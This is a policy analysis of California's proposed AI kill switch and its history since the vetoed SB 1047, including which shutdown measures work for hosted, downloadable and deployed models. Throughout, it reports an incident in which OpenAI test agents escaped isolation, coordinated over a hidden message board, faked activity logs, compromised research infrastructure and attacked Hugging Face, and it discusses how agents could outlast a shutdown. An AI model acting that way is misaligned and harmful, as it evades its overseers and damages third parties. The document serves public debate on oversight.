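| What the switch does | Model served only from its developer's data centres | Model whose weights anyone can download | Agent already on someone else's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off customers | Works | Closes the developer's own service only | Works if the agent is a customer's and still relies on the developer's servers |
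| Stops a training run | Works, but saved versions remain | Prevents the next version only | No effect, unless the agent is part of that run |
| Stops internal copies | Works if the company can find them all | Stops the company's copies only | Works if the agent's model is still running inside the company |
| Disables others' copies | Not needed, unless someone steals the weights | Fails | Up to whoever controls the computers |

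The first column mostly favors Newsom. A developer can refuse customers' requests at any time, and according to Parekh, the US government had Anthropic's best models temporarily withdrawn in June. Developers can also halt a training run without losing much progress, because they routinely save the model during training. But anyone with access to a saved version can still run it, so an order to stop training would also have to cover what the company does with saved versions.

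Cutting off customers would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI needed to stop its internal copies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were taking internal cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full risk. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so a switch that ran on the same infrastructure might have failed. A separate way of cutting the power or the network connection would be safer.

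An agent on someone else's computer may be only a small program that gets its instructions for each step from the developer's model. If the developer cuts off access to the model, the agent can't plan anything new, although any malicious software it has already installed will keep running. If the agent has taken a copy of the weights, or can switch to another company's model, its original developer can't stop it. The computer's owner could still unplug the machine, but only if they know the agent is there. The botnet that Amodei fears would be especially hard to stop, because thousands of owners might each have to act.

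In its paper, OpenAI wants governments to require the services that host and run AI models, and the organisations and people that use them, to secure the systems they control. The proposal is about security, not shutdown, but a kill switch law could reach computers outside the lab in a similar way, by also binding the cloud companies that rent out computing power.

### Models that anyone can download

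Kay's warning about feasibility is right for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no connection to the downloaded copies. It could build in a check that stops the model from running without permission, but anyone with a copy controls the software that runs it and could remove the check. A state could order websites to take the model down, which would slow its spread without affecting existing copies.

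The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on the same day as California's. The report calls open-weight models "difficult to control once released" and notes that Chinese developers are producing more of them. It lists Britain's lack of power to halt deployment and its weak safeguards for irreversible release as separate gaps in the law. Separating them makes sense because the power to halt a service is useless against a file that thousands of people already have, so the state has to act before open-weight models are released.

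California's earlier bills largely avoided the problem. According to the California Assembly's analysis, a 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control", which excludes copies held by other people. The November report proposes independent testing during training and development, which could catch a dangerous model before its release. But the recommendations listed in the governor's summary do not mention downloadable models, and California would struggle to make a Chinese developer submit to testing.

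A switch is still worth pursuing for hosted models and internal copies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, where a switch is feasible. But given these limits, Newsom should not promise that the state could shut down every dangerous AI model.

### Noticing the emergency

Valerie Sizemore, co-leader of Stop AI, a grassroots group that tries to disrupt AI development, doubted that anyone would use the switch in time. She told the Daily Bruin that people rely on AI too much to recognise when it has gone too far: "No one would ever think that they need the kill switch ..."

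The Hugging Face attack supports her conclusion, though for a different reason. OpenAI heard about the attack from the victim, and by then a kill switch could have prevented only further attacks. The recitals in California's order mention agents that worked to hack other companies "undetected for months". In these cases people failed to see what the agents were doing. Better monitoring could partly fix that, but it would not help if people saw what the agents were doing and ignored it, as Sizemore expects.

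A company could automate part of the switch, for instance by cutting an agent's network connection as soon as the agent contacts an address outside the test. This would take seconds and would not depend on anyone's judgement. It would also produce false alarms, and staff who tire of them may turn the system off. Because the agents in the July attack faked parts of their activity logs, the trigger would need to use records that the agents could not alter.

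Sizemore would prefer a court order that stopped companies from developing new models without independent safeguards. She cited Florida, whose attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September. Such an injunction has the advantage that nobody would need to spot the critical moment. But someone has to persuade a judge first, and California's own suit against OpenAI, filed after she spoke, may take years. The two approaches are compatible, since a court can set conditions on development and a kill switch can be used if something still goes wrong.

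She also objected that the switch addresses vague fears of an AI takeover rather than the technology's specific threats. This objection is less persuasive because the order cites actual hacking by AI agents.

CalMatters' *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026), a guest commentary of 2 October, supported the order but called for the state to pay more attention to "delegated authority", people's permission for an AI system to act without asking each time. The reprint, Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), backed this up with METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

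Limiting permissions would help most where a switch is weakest, since an agent that never gets a password or an internet connection has fewer ways to reach other people's computers. But these agents got around their limits to use the message board and leave the test without permission, so California would need to ask whether a company's limits hold as well as what they are. Staff also could not realistically stop 1,200 agents one at a time, so they would need a switch that stops the model all the agents were using.

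### Hospitals and utilities

An emergency shutdown could itself hurt people if a hospital or power company relied on the model. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a 23 November post on a website for corporate risk managers, argues that a shutdown order is only a "paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on the systems that depend on the model. It advises companies that use another firm's model to work out how they would cope without it.

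This is a strong objection to cutting off every customer at once, but it is much weaker against the other kinds of shutdown. No hospital depends on an unfinished training run or on agents in a cybersecurity test. If the danger is inside the lab, the state can order the lab to stop its internal copies and leave the public service running. A hospital with its own downloaded copy could keep using it through any shutdown, because the state has no way to turn off downloaded copies, including those used by criminals.

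When the danger does come from the public service, officials could use a milder measure than a full shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer might slow the model down, block the dangerous function, or move hospitals to an older model. The layered approach that Newsweek describes in California's proposal would allow such measures. Hospitals would still have to test the older model in advance, because software that works with one model can fail with another.

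### Who decides, and on what evidence

The proposals in Sacramento and Washington use different tests for when the government may step in:

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's November report | The state | "In an emergency" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Department of Homeland Security | A "loss-of-control scenario" |
| SAFE AI Act outline (19 November) | Not established | A "serious and immediate danger" |

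According to the Bureau of AI post, "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and officials without clear criteria would have to decide under pressure. The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that its "loss-of-control scenario" means a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition plainly covers the Hugging Face attack. It might also cover an agent that deleted a customer's files, depending on how a court read "risky".

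A precise trigger can fail too, as SB 53's loss-of-control category did with the Hugging Face attack. Legislators could list events that always justify an urgent inquiry, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and let officials judge whether the danger warrants a shutdown.

Officials would also need evidence, and the company holds most of it. In an emergency, the state might have to rely on information from the company it was about to overrule. Independent verifiers working inside the lab could give officials a second account. That is a good reason to set up the audits before the shutdown power, or at least alongside it.

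A power this large could be misused. A governor could threaten a company that had criticised him, and a nervous official might shut down a useful model on weak evidence. Neither risk is unique to AI, and legislators have ordinary ways to reduce them. They could require written reasons, make an order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it, and let the company appeal while the model stays off, so that the appeal would not slow the state's response.

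The November report may also limit misuse by reserving the power for cases where a company refuses to contain a system, as the Lost Coast Outpost describes it. A company could then avoid an order by acting first. But a company cannot refuse to contain something it hasn't noticed, so if the law required a refusal, officials would have to find the problem themselves, contact the company and wait for an answer. A short deadline for that answer would keep the power as a last resort without making it too slow to use.

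Congress may act before California does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. If both governments had the power, one could order a company to shut down a model that the other wanted kept running. As publicly summarised, neither set of proposals settles whose decision would prevail.

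### Testing the switch

A company that has never used its kill switch cannot be sure it works. The Bureau of AI post recommends that companies write down how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks. It also recommends rehearsing the procedure on paper and, where possible, in a live drill.

The November report largely accepts this argument, since it calls for developers to demonstrate the ability, not just assert it. This is stricter than the disclosure requirement in the 2025 version of SB 53. SB 1047 had also required the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

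A successful drill shows only that staff can stop a system that is running normally, which is easier than stopping agents that have hidden copies of themselves or taken over part of the network. In a more useful drill, an independent team would start copies in places unknown to the staff responsible for the shutdown, then count how many were still running an hour later. Companies could do this with internal copies, without affecting customers.

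The recommendations in the official summary do not specify which kinds of shutdown a company must demonstrate, how quickly, or how often. They also don't say which official would order a shutdown or who would decide when a model may restart. Legislators can also draw on the report itself, which contains detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Bullock of LawAI, cited by Newsroom America. The rules for restarting need particular care. A shutdown may last only hours if the company can switch the model back on as soon as it reports a fix, but requiring it to prove first that the model is safe could turn a temporary order into a permanent ban.

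## How the responses compare with the 2024 fight over SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring a kill switch, in August 2024, two years before Newsom asked his agencies whether one could work. Most of the large AI companies took a public position on the bill, and several gave detailed reasons. Almost none of them has commented on the 2026 order, so their 2024 letters about the bill are the best record of how they behave when California is close to passing a strict law.

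### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, cited those figures when he argued that most small start-ups would be exempt, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

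SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. That meant stopping the training run and any copies of the model, including modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers. Michigan Public (2024) called the requirement a "kill switch", the phrase Newsom later used in his order. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

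The bill also required each developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted documents. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that would have started the audits in 2028. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, even if nobody was hurt.

The bill's toughest rule prohibited developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It made an exception for training and "reasonable evaluation". Wiener claims that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could have argued that this prohibition did not apply because its agents were taking an internal evaluation when they escaped. The bill's shutdown, audit and reporting duties had no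 such exception.

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. A company that had spent $1 billion on that computing power would have risked a penalty of $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one, as well as damages.

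### The letters of summer 2024

Meta, which releases models that anyone can download, argued in a June 2024 letter to Wiener that the bill would discourage such releases by holding the original developer responsible for what other people did with a model. Google also wrote to him with its concerns. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, objected that arbitrary and shifting thresholds would burden start-ups. The thresholds could shift, but this is a weak complaint about the final text because few start-ups spend $100 million, the bill's floor, on training one model.

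Anthropic's position in its first letter, dated 23 July, was "support if amended". The company preferred that developers write their own safety plans and face liability if a catastrophe showed that a plan was inadequate. It did not want the state to prescribe safety practices in detail and punish companies before any harm had occurred. It also wanted to remove the duties on cloud companies and a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

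Legislators accepted much of this. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records amended versions on 19 and 22 August. The final bill has no Frontier Model Division, and it limits the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. It also makes the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to whether the company took reasonable care. But it keeps a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and the duties on cloud companies.

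On 21 August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He said the company was not certain of this and still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous". Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but it came closer to doing so than any other leading AI company.

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the security risks of frontier AI instead of leaving them to a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, and that leaving California would not help a company because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. He was right on both points, although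 someone who objects to state regulation itself doesn't need to criticise specific provisions.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, but called the decision tough. Nancy Pelosi, who held the San Francisco seat in Congress that Wiener has since won, had opposed the bill ten days earlier. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) attributes her objection to possible damage to innovation. Eight other Democrats from California's congressional delegation asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Pho (2026) pointed out in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that members of Congress rarely intervene in a state bill.

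AI researchers split as well. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill in a joint letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. Li worried mainly that legal risk would make developers stop sharing models, which university researchers depend on.

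The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by 49 votes to 15 according to JURIST, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, urged Newsom to sign it, some of them contradicting their employers.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, amid what Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, called staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than their actual risks. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards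 to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

The first complaint suggests that the bill covered too few models, while the second suggests that it covered too many uses. Someone who took only the first seriously would extend the bill to dangerous small models, not veto it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on Substack as thezvi, disputed the second, arguing that the state has to make sure developers build a system safely because it cannot enforce restrictions on how people use the system afterwards.

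The Hugging Face attack makes Mowshowitz's argument the stronger one. The agents belonged to one of the world's largest AI developers and escaped during an internal test, so a law that applied only to high-risk uses by customers could easily have failed to cover them. Newsom's warning about small models may still prove right, since the attack does not show that they are safe.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He said a California-only approach to regulation "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, as long as it was based on evidence. His veto message does not discuss the kill switch, the audits or the 72-hour deadline.

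Wiener responded to the veto by saying that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. The veto message had cited the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks as an example of work already under way. The Trump administration renamed the institute the following year and changed its emphasis, which strengthens Wiener's point.

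### A narrower law in 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published in June, drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations to give legislators a framework. In a press release, the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a way to help protect Californians while AI continued to develop.

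Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to implement the group's recommendations. The California Assembly analysis calls it narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "light-touch". SB 53 kept the idea of written safety plans, along with incident reports, whistleblower protections and enforcement by the attorney general. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the duties on cloud companies.

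Late amendments narrowed SB 53 further, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly. SB 1047 had protected contractors, and the November report would do so again. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

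Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. OpenAI took no clear position on the bill, but in August 2025 it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed certain federal or European ones. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz disliked it because it regulated how companies develop AI, which the firm thought would squeeze out start-ups. Google's position on the final bill is not established. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Thomas Woodside, co-founder of Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, has since urged Newsom and the Legislature to enact the November recommendations.

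### From SB 1047 to the November report

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | The order (September 2026) | The November report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop training and every copy they control | No requirement | Study a "kill switch" that outsiders verify | Developers must demonstrate the ability; the state may order a shutdown in an emergency |
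| Audits | Yearly, by an auditor the developer hires | No requirement | Study placing verifiers inside labs | Independent testing against state standards; the state to consider assigning auditors |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours; covers some incidents that hurt no one | Usually within 15 days; loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury | Study a wider definition | Wider definition; within 48 hours |
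| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for the most serious violations | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None in the official summary |

The SB 53 penalty comes from Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

The November report's proposals go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, on shutdown, audits and the speed of reporting. SB 1047 would have required companies to build a kill switch, but the report's proposals would let the state decide when to use it. SB 1047 would have let each developer hire its own auditor, which the report suggests changing. But SB 1047 had higher penalties. If legislators kept SB 53's limit, a company that had spent $1 billion training a model would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, compared with $100 million under SB 1047.

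The companies have said very little about proposals that are in several ways stricter than the ones they opposed in 2024. In the next table, an empty cell means no statement is known. The last column gives each party's closest other position in 2026, which does not count as a response to California.

| | On SB 1047, 2024 | On the order or the November report | Closest other position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
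| OpenAI | Opposed | | Backed Illinois's law on yearly outside audits |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Encouraged that the report advances discussion of independent evaluation | Wants governments to require outside evaluators |
| Google | Raised concerns | | Agreed to hire an auditor under the White House Accord |
| Meta | Opposed | | Agreed to hire an auditor under the White House Accord |
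| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | | |
| Elon Musk | Supported | | Reportedly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown |
| Nancy Pelosi | Opposed | | |
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Supported | | Urged labs to admit independent overseers |
| AI company employees | More than 100 supported it | Jason Wolfe, who has worked at OpenAI, backed many of the report's ideas | More than 1,000 asked Washington to help pace automated AI development |
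| Scott Wiener | Wrote it | | Wants a federal kill switch requirement, testing and audits |

Only OpenAI has clearly changed its position on a binding state law, and that law is in Illinois. Anthropic has moved from qualified approval of regulation to asking for it. Musk and Hinton already supported regulation in 2024. The table shows less opposition from Google and Meta than in 2024, but no support from either for anything California has proposed.

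### Did the incidents change minds?

The incidents of 2026 explain Newsom's behaviour well. In the order, he justifies acting by citing AI agents hacking other companies and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. Kuang also links Newsom's "change of tune" to growing public alarm.

They also explain some of OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI argues in its paper on democratic governance that its investigations of the Hugging Face attack show why the whole industry needs stronger safety standards. Kwon's 2024 letter treated the risk as a reason for federal action at some later point, whereas the new paper encourages governments to "act urgently".

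But the companies had started to support regulation before the public knew about the attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. OpenAI praised Newsom's leadership on AI in April, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit law in May, and Amodei called for mandatory testing in June. The attack can't have caused these earlier positions, although it may well have strengthened the companies' later statements.

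The attack did not change everyone's mind. The Business Software Alliance still opposed SB 813 on 25 August, more than a month after the disclosure, even though SB 813 required no one to undergo an audit. Its opposition suggests that the incidents had not persuaded the industry as a whole that it needed outside checks.

### Is it just that a study costs nothing?

A company gains little by attacking a study, particularly a popular one. It can wait for a bill, see which proposals survive, and save its lobbying for those. The timing of the 2024 fight supports this explanation. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Meta's letter came about four months later and OpenAI's after six. Nobody could introduce a bill based on the November report before 7 December 2026. On the 2024 timetable, the companies' most important letters might not arrive until the summer of 2027.

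In 2025 Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association praised the California working group's draft report for taking care not to duplicate existing rules, according to CalMatters. The association then opposed SB 53, which put the group's recommendations into law, unless legislators amended it. It could consistently think the report sensible and the bill badly drafted. A company's polite response to the November report therefore does not necessarily mean it will support the bill.

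This explanation fits Google and Meta best, because neither has publicly committed to state regulation. It does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which will require them to pay for an audit every year, when they could have stayed quiet about that bill too.

### Changed views or changed interests?

OpenAI's preferences may have changed less than its tactics. In 2024 it wanted federal rules in place of a patchwork. In 2025 it wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules. In 2026 it supports "harmonized frameworks" and has accepted similar state laws as a way to get them. All three positions would spare OpenAI from having to follow conflicting rules. But the chance of a federal law had fallen, since Congress had neither passed one nor agreed to override the states. On this reading, OpenAI would support a Californian audit rule that matched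 Illinois's. The November report goes much further than Illinois, so OpenAI would probably resist a rule based on it.

A shutdown requirement would also burden OpenAI less than it would have two years ago. On 2 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the company was already developing an automated shutdown system. Constantin adds that since August the European Union has been able to order a model off its market. Companies that sell in Europe must therefore already plan for a government withdrawing their product. California's proposed power would reach further, because it could also apply to copies inside the lab, but these companies are more used to the idea than they were in 2024.

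A real change of view is more plausible in Anthropic's case. Its July 2024 letter opposed prescriptive rules that the state would enforce before any harm occurred. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that models that fail safety tests should not be released, which is a clear case of enforcement before harm. His stated reason is that AI has become much more capable and is now helping to build its successors. The change also suits Anthropic commercially, as Karpf argued in September. Both motives could have played a part, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

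Cuéllar, who helped shape California's policy, now works at Anthropic. He and 12 others wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on how California should carry out SB 53. The report appeared eight days before the November recommendations. These ties may make Anthropic more comfortable with the state's approach, and they give critics of the company's influence a concrete example to cite.

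When legislators publish a bill that would hurt the companies that now favour regulation, the companies' responses will help show whether they have changed their views or are following their interests. A bill requiring the state to assign auditors would be a good test, since Anthropic and OpenAI can currently choose their own. If they support it, a change of view becomes the more likely explanation for their position. If they support mandatory audits but insist on choosing the auditor, their interests probably explain more.

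### Did Newsom reverse his veto?

The case that Newsom reversed himself is that he vetoed SB 1047, which required a kill switch, outside audits and quick incident reports, and two years later asked for advice on requiring all three. The November report, which he has adopted as a blueprint, is stricter than the bill on several of them. It also applies to frontier models and large developers, so it relies on the kind of size threshold that he said would give the public false security. In the spring, the R Street Institute had already accused him of abandoning the veto's reasoning with his order on state purchasing.

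Newsom's defenders can reply that he did more or less what he promised in the veto message. He had asked for evidence, and he then convened experts, signed a law based on their report, and returned to the subject when AI agents began attacking real companies. In the order he asks about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of each proposal, the kind of question he said SB 1047 skipped. He had also said that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, and in the order he blames Congress for failing to act. He never criticised the kill switch or the audits in the veto message, so studying them now does not contradict it.

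The second reading is right about evidence, since Newsom has been fairly consistent in wanting research before legislation. It is wrong about size, because he had already dropped his objection to size thresholds in 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. He has never publicly explained why a threshold that was misleading in 2024 became acceptable a year later. The most likely reason is that SB 53 required much less of the companies above the threshold, so a misplaced threshold mattered less. That reason would not apply to a law based on the November report, which would require a great deal of them.

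He has also not delivered the "severe consequences for bad actors" that he said in the veto message should be "clear and enforceable". SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, the order contains none, and the official summary of the November report includes no proposal to increase them.
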